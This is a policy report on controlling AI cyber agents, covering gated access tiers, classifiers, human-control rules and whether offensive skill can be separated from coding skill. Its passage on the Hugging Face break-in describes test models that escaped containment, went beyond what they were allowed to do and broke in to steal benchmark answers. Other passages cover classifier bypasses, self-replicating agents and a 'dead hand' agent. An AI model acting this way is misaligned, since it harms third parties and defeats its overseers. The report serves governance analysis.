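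Restricting who may use a model also works regardless of how the model gained its skill. Anthropic says it did not deliberately teach Mythos Preview to hack, but it could still decide who used the model. Providers can correct mistakes quickly, without retraining, by loosening a filter that blocks too much or closing an abusive account, and they have records of what each customer did.

Restricting access also gives defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a limited time to equip defenders before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. Most programmers would lose little in the meantime because they rarely need a working exploit.

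All of this assumes that attackers need the provider's model, and that the provider isn't the one running the agent.

### From Project Glasswing to identity checks

Project Glasswing kept access to Mythos Preview very limited, with Anthropic choosing which organisations could use it. In June 2026, the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners. At the time, it expected to block high-risk dual use on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors", so the blocking was partly a substitute for customer checks it did not yet have.

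Those checks now exist. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in the version of October 2026, has three tiers, and each includes the Mythos models from Mythos 5.1 onwards:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
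| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

In six months, access to Mythos expanded from hand-picked partners to any open-source maintainer who can show a passport, describe their security work and pass the review. Maintainers get a more restricted version than professional testers do, and every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

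Red Team Access requires more proof. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. All applicants for this tier must attest to background checks and to limits on their outgoing network traffic. A criminal could fake some of this with a front company, but doing so would take time and leave evidence.

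The programme also lets a security firm use Claude to work for a client if the firm's own staff run the model and review the results. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let outsiders write prompts to the less restricted model, because Anthropic wouldn't control access through those products.

OpenAI has chosen wider access. It told Nextgov/FCW, in *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), that it prefers this to limiting advanced capabilities to a very small group of partners. OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added tiers later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Since August, the Blue tier of its Daybreak programme has lifted the filters around general models, and the Red tier has given access to the cyber-specialised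 ones. OpenAI accepts individuals as well as organisations in both tiers, and since September it has required individuals to log in with a hardware security key.

Both companies can check who a customer is far better than they can check what the customer is allowed to attack. An in-house red team that applies to Anthropic confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. To verify this, Anthropic would have to contact the owner of every target, and nothing in its published rules suggests that it does. A dishonest employee at an approved firm could therefore misuse the access until monitoring detected the misuse. Both companies require most participants to accept some form of monitoring, and Anthropic normally requires them to let it keep their data.

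### What the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 block

Classifiers screen requests from customers outside these programmes. Anthropic set the classifiers on Claude Opus 5, since succeeded by Opus 5.5, to let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but to block penetration testing, exploit generation, and scanning compiled programs for flaws.

Having a program's source code is a rough sign of owning it. A company usually has the source of its own software, while an outsider often has only the compiled program. But anyone can read the source of FreeBSD, and a hospital that wants to check a device it bought may have only the compiled version.

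Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. It gives no absolute rate, so we can't tell whether a typical programmer would be interrupted daily or almost never. An interruption is less disruptive than it used to be, because Anthropic's own apps send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, by default.

Looser filters made sense for Opus 5 because it was far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities, though close at finding them. A user who bypassed its classifiers would therefore gain less.

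False alarms are still a real drawback. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code in April to find interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, scripts that a version-control program runs automatically. The safeguards blocked the request as a cyber violation and directed him to the verification programme.

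Attackers can also split the work, using a public model to find a flaw in open-source code, which the classifiers permit, and another provider's model to exploit it. Neither provider would see the whole attack. The bypass of Fable 5 also showed that a harmless-looking request to repair code can produce much of what an attacker wants. Classifiers therefore work best alongside records of each account's activity over time.

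### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each intrusion.

Anthropic noticed the attackers' activity, closed their accounts and notified victims. This is the best evidence that a provider can act as a gatekeeper. If the attackers had run a model on their own machines, no provider would have had records to examine.

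Some of the intrusions succeeded before the safeguards worked. Nobody outside the company can check its estimate of Claude's share, and nobody knows how many similar campaigns went unnoticed.

However, the campaign is stronger evidence against open access than against gated access. The attackers only had to tell the model that they were doing defensive testing. Under the current rules, they would have had to pass an identity check to get a model with fewer restrictions, and to apply as an organisation with evidence of its security work to get one that helps with penetration tests. A state-backed group could probably meet these requirements, but they would deter many criminals.

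### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal data and credentials. It did not know which model the system used.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that the models were its own. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, the test of exploitation skill, in an environment it had intended to be isolated. The models had been made less likely to refuse requests, and OpenAI had left its usual classifiers off to measure their full ability. The models escaped to the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test's answers, and broke in to get them.

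OpenAI's technical report lists several missed warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. The responders shut down the affected copy, blocked the known weaknesses, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents found another way out the next day and were inside Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

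Customer checks would not have prevented this, because no customer was involved. OpenAI argues that its production guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe, which may be true, but they can do so only when they are turned on.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day, after finding cases where Claude may have reached the internet. The incidents it identified went back to April and involved three models, which were running without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to customer use.

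A deployment rule should therefore cover developers' own tests as well as their sales. The US has made some progress on this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, so its effect on testing depends on how seriously each company takes it.

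### The defender who was locked out

During the attack, Hugging Face's security team also needed a model to read large amounts of real attack code so the team could find out what the intruder had done. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. According to Fortune (2026), the team had turned to a model from a leading US company that Hugging Face did not name.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Its agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The safeguards on commercial models therefore hindered the victim but not the attacking models, which ran without them.

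Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against the safeguards. It advises having a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the incident.

Gated programmes could fix much of this by approving likely victims in advance. Anthropic's lowest tier now covers incident response, and it aims to process applications within two days. That is quick for an application, but the attackers moved through Hugging Face's network over a single weekend. A provider could also offer emergency access within an hour to any organisation that proves it controls the affected systems. Attackers would try to abuse this, so the emergency version should perhaps read and explain attack code but refuse to write it.

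Even pre-approved access wouldn't suit every victim. Hugging Face valued keeping all attack data and stolen credentials on its own systems, but Anthropic normally requires everyone in its programme to accept data retention. Anthropic makes exceptions for some organisations and plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control.

### The US executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that gave the government a role in early access to AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, with advice from other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of cyber capability.

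A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps select. Selected defenders therefore get the model before the public, which may never get it. The order separately creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, which helps defenders use their head start.

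The order explicitly creates no authority for compulsory licensing, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department issued its export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 followed later that month. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that only government-approved organisations could use the model, even with its safeguards on. A developer that had seen Anthropic switch off two products might not have felt entirely free to decline.

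The detailed framework followed in August, but the White House has not published it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either phrase. The framework also calls for detailed logs of who accesses a model during the government's review.

The framework does little to address accidents like the one at Hugging Face. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found that the framework includes no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release. The European Union's AI Act does require providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

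### An international version

Other states couldn't copy a secret framework, but they could agree on minimum rules for companies that offer autonomous cyber agents.

The first step would be for all providers to apply the same customer checks, because a customer rejected by one can otherwise go to another. States could require providers to confirm a customer's identity, ask for evidence of permission to test, keep records and cut off abusers. They could use some existing credentials. Anthropic already accepts membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international body, and accreditation from testing schemes such as CREST. If every provider recognised the same credentials, an honest firm in Brazil could prove itself once instead of separately to each provider. Providers could also warn one another about customers they had removed, and customers removed by mistake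 would have a right to appeal.

Access for the most sensitive work is much harder to share between countries. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access jointly with the US government, and a Chinese or Indian grid operator would be very unlikely to describe its weak points to that government to get a model. Each state would probably insist on approving testers for its own infrastructure. It could then approve its own hackers too, and customer checks can't prevent that.

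A treaty that required incident reports would need to count near misses as incidents. If it required a report only when an agent harmed an outside organisation, OpenAI would have had nothing to report until it connected its tests to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. If it also covered any escape from a test environment, the internet access that staff noticed in late May would have triggered a report about six weeks before the escape that led to the break-in. A report wouldn't have stopped the tests by itself, but OpenAI would have had to explain to somebody outside the company why it was continuing them.

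OpenAI already advises its Daybreak customers to isolate the agent, specify which systems it may touch, and review risky actions before they run. In OpenAI's coding tool, an automatic reviewer can assess actions that need extra permissions and block destructive ones. To limit unattended operation, a treaty could make following this advice a condition of access and require operators to keep someone on call who can shut the agent down.

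It makes more sense for a person to approve the list of targets, and for the network to block the agent from reaching anything else, than for a person to approve every action. The agent can then work quickly on the approved targets. Requiring approval for every action would be excessive, since reviewing the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log at one minute each would have taken nearly 300 hours.

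These limits would mostly prevent accidents. The people behind the 2025 campaign supervised their agent and approved its important steps, so they would have complied with a supervision rule despite their malicious purpose.

### Models without a gatekeeper

Users can run an open-weight model without going through a provider. Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 without telling anyone its identity or purpose, and an attacker can do the same. The user can also remove the model's refusals, run it without classifiers, and keep no records.

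A government can still review the weights before a company publishes them, but the US framework excludes open models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that officials told companies in August that they were considering including them. This change would have little effect on foreign developers. An industry adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

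States could restrict some users by requiring cloud companies to check their customers and watch for attacks. A company that offers a ready-made version of an open model could do this much as Anthropic does. It would see much less if the customer rented bare machines and installed the model privately, and nothing if the customer owned the machines. The rule would mainly affect attackers without the money or skill to run a large model themselves.

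Customer checks restrict access only to the skill that a hosted model has beyond the best open-weight one, and only until open-weight models catch up. Overly strict checks could also make matters worse by giving defenders who are refused access a reason to switch to open-weight models. The more legitimate security work moves to those models, the harder it becomes for any government to restrict them without taking tools away from the people it wants to protect.

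## Requiring human control when states use cyber agents

Customer checks can't restrain a government that runs an AI agent on its own machines. Another approach is to let states have such agents but regulate their use. A human-control rule would require a person to authorise the agent's actions, supervise it, or at least be able to stop it.

### The case for regulating conduct

A rule about conduct applies to an act, such as breaking into a foreign power company's network, so nobody has to decide whether a coding agent is a weapon or how much of a dataset is offensive. The rule stays relevant when the next general model is better at hacking, and it places no burden on defenders who test their own systems.

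States are also better placed than criminals to follow such a rule. Armed forces and intelligence agencies already have commanders, lawyers and records of who approved what. Controlling their cyber agents is in their own interest too, because malware can spread far beyond its target. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017. Each was a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt to the systems it encountered, but together they did more than $14 billion in damage worldwide.

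Requiring approval would also limit how many cyber operations a state can run, as a shortage of skilled labour happens to do today. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article based on a March 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites Jon Bateman's research on Russian cyber operations in Ukraine. Within weeks of the 2022 invasion, Russian operators had used up their initial technical resources and turned to cruder methods. Capable agents would ease that shortage, but if an officer has to approve each operation, the number of officers still limits the number of operations.

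The main drawback is that a victim can't easily tell whether a human approved an intrusion. The rule also doesn't cover criminals, so it could only supplement other limits.

### Four kinds of human control

Governments mean different things by human control. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that British military policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states told UN talks on autonomous weapons that they favoured "meaningful human control". None of these phrases tells a programmer when an agent has to stop and ask. For cyber agents, human control could mean any of these requirements:

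- Action approval: the agent proposes each step, such as running a command or sending an email, and can't take it until a person agrees.
- Target approval: a person decides in advance which systems the agent may enter and what effects it may cause there, such as copying files or disabling a server. The agent chooses the steps.
- Supervision: the agent acts without asking, while a person watches what it does and has a working way to stop it.
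- Preset limits: the agent's makers restrict how long it runs, how far it spreads and what types of target it may touch. These limits apply even when nobody is watching.

Military writers often say that a human who must approve an action first is "in the loop" and one who can only intervene is "on the loop". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) relates these two terms to the Pentagon's own levels of autonomy. The two terms fit missiles better than cyber agents because one launch hits one target, so approving the launch is almost the same as approving the target. A cyber agent may take thousands of actions against a single target, and an officer who approved the target may know nothing about most of them.

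### One operation under each requirement

Suppose a state at war wants to shut down the software that manages fuel at an enemy air base. A contractor runs the software from its own network. The state gives an AI agent six weeks to break into that network and stop the pumps.

Target approval takes the most work at the planning stage. An officer has to name the fuel system and the contractor's network and specify what the agent may do to them, such as stopping the pumps for two days without causing a spill or a fire. Someone also has to write the preset limits, such as an expiry date, a maximum number of copies and a ban on touching hospitals.

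The agent then scans the contractor's public servers and reads about its staff. Action approval requires the officer to agree to hundreds of nearly harmless steps, while supervision requires only that somebody follow the agent's log.

To get in, the agent writes an exploit for the contractor's remote-login server. Action approval is more useful here, because an expert might notice that the exploit could crash the server and alert the defenders. Target approval lets the agent proceed, since the server is on the list. If the agent instead plans to send a malicious email to an employee's personal account, it needs approval, because that account is not on the list.

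Once inside, the agent discovers that the server also manages fuel for a civilian airport. An agent working under target approval should stop and ask, because the officer approved effects only on the base. An agent under supervision carries on unless the supervisor notices the airport in time. A preset ban on civilian targets works only if the agent recognises the airport as civilian. Even action approval could fail, because the command that affects the airport may look just like earlier ones.

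Next the agent installs itself and stays silent for three weeks so that its traffic doesn't give it away. During that time nobody can approve its actions or supervise it, and only the preset limits still apply.

Finally, the agent stops the pumps. Under action approval, this requires an order on the day. Target approval, given six weeks earlier, would technically allow the attack even if the two countries had since signed a ceasefire. The best combination for this operation is probably target approval and preset limits throughout, with a new decision by a person just before the agent does any damage. After the attack, a limit on spread would require the agent to delete its copies, and a supervisor would want proof that it had.

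### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The best-known military rule on autonomy is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon last reissued in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the original 2012 version did not ban autonomous weapons or contain the phrase "human in the loop".

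The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. A weapon must finish its task within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from its operator.

None of this applies to cyber agents, because the directive explicitly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The 2012 version had a similar exclusion, which Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) linked to the Pentagon's wish to respond quickly to computer threats. Even without the exclusion, the directive would cover only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it does not bind the CIA.

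Several of the directive's rules would suit cyber agents well. One requires a new senior review if a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, missions or targets takes it beyond what officials approved. For a cyber agent, such a change might be replacing its model with a stronger one. The limit on geographic area would need more adaptation, because a single company's network may have servers in several countries.

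The exclusion may not last. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would require human judgment by law, without defining what that involves, and would codify some of the directive's testing rules. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. If it has the same scope as the directive, it will also leave out cyber agents.

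AI vendors are unlikely to fill the gap through their contracts. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that they accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took coercive action against the company.

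### US cyber operations policy in 2026

The US government openly wants more autonomy in cyber operations. President Trump's March 2026 cyber strategy, quoted by Just Security, promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption. The rules for the military's offensive operations are mostly classified, so outsiders can't tell how much human control they require.

A public White House memorandum from August, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), gives a better idea of what written rules can look like. It lets vetted American companies break into the systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They can't approve an operation that is likely to kill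 or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law.

This is a form of target approval with a limit on effects. The memorandum also requires a company to stop the operation and notify the government immediately if it finds it has gone beyond what the officials approved, for example by hitting a computer in the United States. The government can require each company to put up at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

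The memorandum doesn't mention AI, but a company that used an agent would have to meet the same conditions. It would need to know what the agent was doing and be able to halt it, which in practice means supervising it. But the programme covers only companies acting against criminals, and the government could apply looser rules to its own hackers.

### International law

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous cyber agents, so lawyers apply older rules to them. The UN Charter restricts the use of force between states, and many governments accept that a cyberattack can count as force if it does the kind of damage a bomb would. In war, attackers must distinguish military from civilian targets, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

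These rules concern the choice of target and the likely harm. They don't require a person to approve each step, but they do create an indirect need for control. A commander who can't predict whether an agent will spread from an air base to an airport can hardly judge whether the attack is proportionate. If the risk of losing control is high enough, the attack may be unlawful because nobody can direct it at a military target.

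Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, also requires its members to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. An agent built to cause physical damage would probably need such a review. Members choose how to do the review and can keep the results secret. The US has not joined the protocol.

Most state hacking is espionage outside any war, so the rules on armed conflict don't apply. The main controls are domestic, such as the US requirement for presidential approval of covert action. A state still can't escape responsibility for its cyber agent by saying the software made the decision.

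### What governments agreed in Lima, Shenzhen and Geneva

Presidents Biden and Xi set a precedent in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar take such public statements as a sign that nuclear-armed states share a preference for keeping AI out of launch authority. The Lima statement was easy to make because it concerns one rare decision that neither leader wanted to delegate. A similar commitment on hacking would be harder, because governments make decisions about hacking every day and many would like to delegate more of them.

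In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's article *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

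Bessent's wording would permit almost anything except an agent starting a war on its own. Under it, the officer who set the goal for the fuel attack was "involved", even if nobody checked on the agent for the next six weeks. The wording would presumably cover an army's attack on an air base, but it's less clear that it would cover spying by a civilian agency. China's phrase is broader because it isn't limited to the military, but it leaves "control" undefined.

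On 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

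The Geneva talks have been about lethal weapons, so an agent that copies files or turns off a server seems to fall outside them. An agent that disabled a hospital's ventilators could kill, but a government could argue that it was not a weapon system in the sense the negotiators meant. The drafters could settle this by naming cyber agents in the text, though adding another disputed subject would make agreement harder.

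### The case that military agents could cause a catastrophe

Dubber and Lazar, philosophers at the Australian National University, argue that fully autonomous military cyber agents could cause a catastrophe long before anyone builds a superintelligence. In 2025 they found that specialised AI tools could already carry out nearly every stage of a cyberattack with little or no human help. The tools were weakest at the last stage, in which the attacker decides how and when to achieve the goal. That weakness now looks smaller, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 chose their own target and reached it without human direction.

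Dubber and Lazar give two reasons for states to point such agents at critical infrastructure. Threatening another country's electricity, fuel or water is a strong form of coercion. An agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand", which retaliates automatically if an attack destroys its government or cuts it off from the internet. This might appeal to small states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect the resulting arms race to push states into using agents before fully testing them.

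A rogue drone eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a rogue software agent could copy itself. It might also split its model across many hacked machines and store each piece several times, so that the model could be rebuilt from the surviving copies. Defenders might never know whether they had found every copy.

This last step is the most speculative. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that slow, unreliable connections would hamper a model spread over hacked machines, but they consider this an engineering problem that well-funded states could probably solve in a few years. They respond to the objection that defenders would notice such large transfers by citing several real breaches in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network without timely detection. Those cases suggest that an agent could hide copies of itself, but they don't show that a model distributed this way could run fast enough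 to carry out an attack.

Dubber and Lazar don't expect a ban to help. Offensive tools are cheap, their use is easy to deny, and exploits become useless once a state shows them to inspectors. Code also leaks, as when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. A ban might also make defenders complacent. Dubber and Lazar would rather have governments keep agents away from proxy groups, develop ways to detect and disable rogue agents, and maintain manual controls for power and water systems.

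Some of these objections apply less to human control than to a ban. A state that promises that people will approve its agents' targets can keep its agents and exploits, and doesn't have to show them to anyone. But a dead hand would break almost any human-control rule, because it is designed to attack when no person is left to decide. A promise not to build one would be closer to the 2024 nuclear statement than a general promise about hacking would.

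### The IAPS proposals

IAPS studies what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which can run an entire operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and costs at least $1 million. It thinks such agents could be feasible before the end of the decade. It considers a complete loss of control unlikely but serious enough to prepare for.

The institute's argument for human control depends more on the risk of escalation. Decades of hacking between rival states have rarely led to serious conflict, which the institute attributes partly to careful human operators and to governments' ability to pause, redirect or abort an operation. An agent that strayed into systems connected to nuclear command could start a crisis before its government could explain. Escalation is probably a better reason for human control than the self-rebuilding agent, since the argument draws on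 a long record of real operations. But nobody knows how much the ability to abort helped prevent conflict in the past, and how much was due to the limited damage that most hacking does.

Like Dubber and Lazar, IAPS considers a blanket ban unrealistic. It wants states to promise not to use autonomous agents against nuclear command, control and communications systems, and to confirm that existing norms against attacking critical infrastructure and civilians apply to agents. For the US, it proposes requiring executive-level authorisation and a documented risk assessment for high-risk offensive operations.

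GPT-6 Cyber made out-of-bounds attacks in only 0.07% of test runs, which is some evidence that agents can respect such limits. At that rate, 10,000 operations would still produce about seven violations, and boundaries are rarely marked as clearly in real networks as in tests.

### Machine speed

Military planners object that an agent that waits for permission will lose to one that doesn't. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Baldoni (2026) accepts that defenders have to act at machine speed, but distinguishes between acting on one's own systems and on other people's. Governments could authorise limited defensive measures in advance, such as blocking connections, cancelling passwords and isolating machines. Entering an adversary's network, or a third country's, would need government approval each time.

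Target approval answers the objection about speed in most cases, because it delays an operation only once, at the start, and many of the most valuable intrusions take months. Chinese intelligence spent months inside the US Office of Personnel Management's networks before the theft of millions of security-clearance files came to light in 2015, so an extra day of review would hardly have mattered.

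Baldoni's rule has a greater downside when the attack comes from somebody else's hacked computer. Suppose a server in a neutral country is shutting down hospitals, and the quickest way to stop it is to break into it. A government could keep an official on duty who can decide within minutes, but patients may be harmed in those minutes. The delay still seems worth accepting, because an agent that misidentifies the server's owner could attack a second country by mistake. Speed also makes mistakes harder to contain, as IAPS warns, so if two states both removed human control, both could end up less safe.

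### Approval as a formality

Human control may also be only nominal. Suppose the agent attacking the air base runs 15,000 commands over six weeks, or 30 working days. An officer who has to approve every command will have less than a minute for each of the 500 she reviews a day, and will soon approve them out of habit. She will also depend on the agent's own account of what each command does.

Target approval might reduce the same operation to ten decisions, which leaves three working days for each. But an officer could still approve something as vague as "disrupt enemy logistics" and leave every real choice to the agent. The August memorandum guards against this by requiring standard templates for identifying targets and written approval of each package. Under the memorandum, officials must also use automation to streamline the programme where appropriate. If one AI system writes the request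 and another summarises it for the person who signs, the signature may provide little human control.

Agencies could test whether approval works by having an inspector occasionally insert requests with deliberate errors, such as a civilian hospital on the target list, and record how often officers catch them. If officers missed half of these errors, the agency would know that it had too many requests or too few people.

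### Loss of contact inside the target network

Humans need a connection to an agent to supervise it, but that connection can expose the agent to defenders, and some valuable networks have no link to the internet. The most useful agents may therefore be impossible to supervise. IAPS expects attackers to leave small AI models on compromised machines, where the models would make tactical decisions without outside guidance. Early versions of such malware already exist.

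States could prepare for lost contact by setting limits on their agents in advance. For example, an agent could delete itself after two weeks unless a person renewed its permission to operate. An agent could also be allowed to collect information while out of contact but do no damage until someone had restored the connection and given a new order. Under both rules, losing contact restrains the agent instead of triggering an attack, as it would in a dead hand system.

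States would lose some operations if they had to keep cyber agents under human control. An enemy could defeat an agent without finding it by blocking its messages for two weeks. A spy agency might accept that, but an army at war may not.

The limits also have to hold against an agent that is good at breaking limits. After the escape of OpenAI's test models, a state would be unwise to rely on an expiry date that the agent could rewrite. IAPS recommends investing in integrity monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms. For example, a second, simpler program could travel with the agent, check its behaviour and shut it down if necessary. But both programs would run on an enemy's computer, where the enemy could tamper with them. An enemy might also exploit a remote shutdown command, which must work only for the agent's owner. IAPS accepts that technical safeguards won't be enough alone, so it also wants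 senior officials to approve high-risk operations. If an agent can't carry reliable limits, those officials should probably refuse to send it anywhere they can't reach it.

### States that deny the operation

A state that denies carrying out a cyberattack is unlikely to disclose which officer approved it. It can also use a criminal group or contractor and claim that they acted alone. Baldoni adds that investigators will now have to work out whether a government ordered an agent's harmful behaviour, or whether the agent acted unexpectedly, malfunctioned or fell under someone else's control. A government could falsely claim that a deliberate attack was an accident, and might not be believed if it reported a real accident.

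The August memorandum shows how denial can also endanger the other side. It directs officials to assume that a foreign criminal group is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. If the group is secretly working for a state, an American company could attack that state's operation while believing it was fighting crime. The two governments might then disagree about whether one had attacked the other.

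A state can enforce human control over its cyber agents internally, even if it keeps the rule secret. Legislators on an intelligence committee can inspect approval records that foreign governments will never see, and officers who expect that inspection may be more careful. The state also gets much of the benefit whether or not its rivals do the same, since its own agents become less likely to hit the wrong country. But states can't be confident in each other's rules if those rules are secret. They would need a way to check, or at least an agreed principle that a state is responsible for everything its agents do, whether or not an officer approved it. That principle would remove the incentive to leave the human out and blame the machine, but only where investigators can trace the agent to the state that sent it.

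## Can offensive skill be separated from coding skill?

Rules about who may run a cyber agent, or who must approve its targets, do not limit the agent's skill. Governments would need fewer of these rules if developers could build models that code well without being good at hacking. A pledge not to reward models for break-ins is useful only if developers can separate the two skills at least partly.

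### What each answer predicts

If offensive skill is inseparable from coding skill, a model with no cyber training should hack about as well as a cyber-trained model that codes equally well. If the skills are separable, the cyber-trained model should hack better, and leaving out cyber training should not make the other model worse at ordinary coding.

A gap between coding skill and offensive skill could appear and then close as general models improve, in which case leaving out cyber training would only delay offensive skill. Whether the two can be separated may also depend on the offensive task, such as finding flaws, exploiting them or moving through a network.

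The ideal experiment would train one strong model twice, with and without cyber tasks, and test both versions on coding and hacking. Moonshot came closest with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its results don't show how the filter affected coding ability. Anthropic's models allow a rougher comparison on more tests.

### Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks. Quartz (2026) reports that the company had made the same choice for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, released in June, was Anthropic's strongest model for cyber work at the time.

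Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are close in general ability. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic scores Opus 5 at 160.7 and Mythos 5 at 159.5 on an index that combines its benchmark results, with margins of error that almost completely overlap. Opus 5 also did better than Mythos 5 on CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose faults that Anthropic's engineers once tracked down in the company's own systems. So if Mythos 5 hacks better, general ability is unlikely to be the reason.

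The table compares the three models with their safeguards switched off. The last column shows how far Opus 5 moved from Opus 4.8's score towards Mythos 5's.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 97% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
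| CyScenarioBench: simulated attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top exploit score | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

On Firefox, for example, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 produced 199 and 109 more exploits than Opus 4.8, respectively. If Anthropic kept cyber tasks out of the training of both Opus models, general progress closed about 55% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

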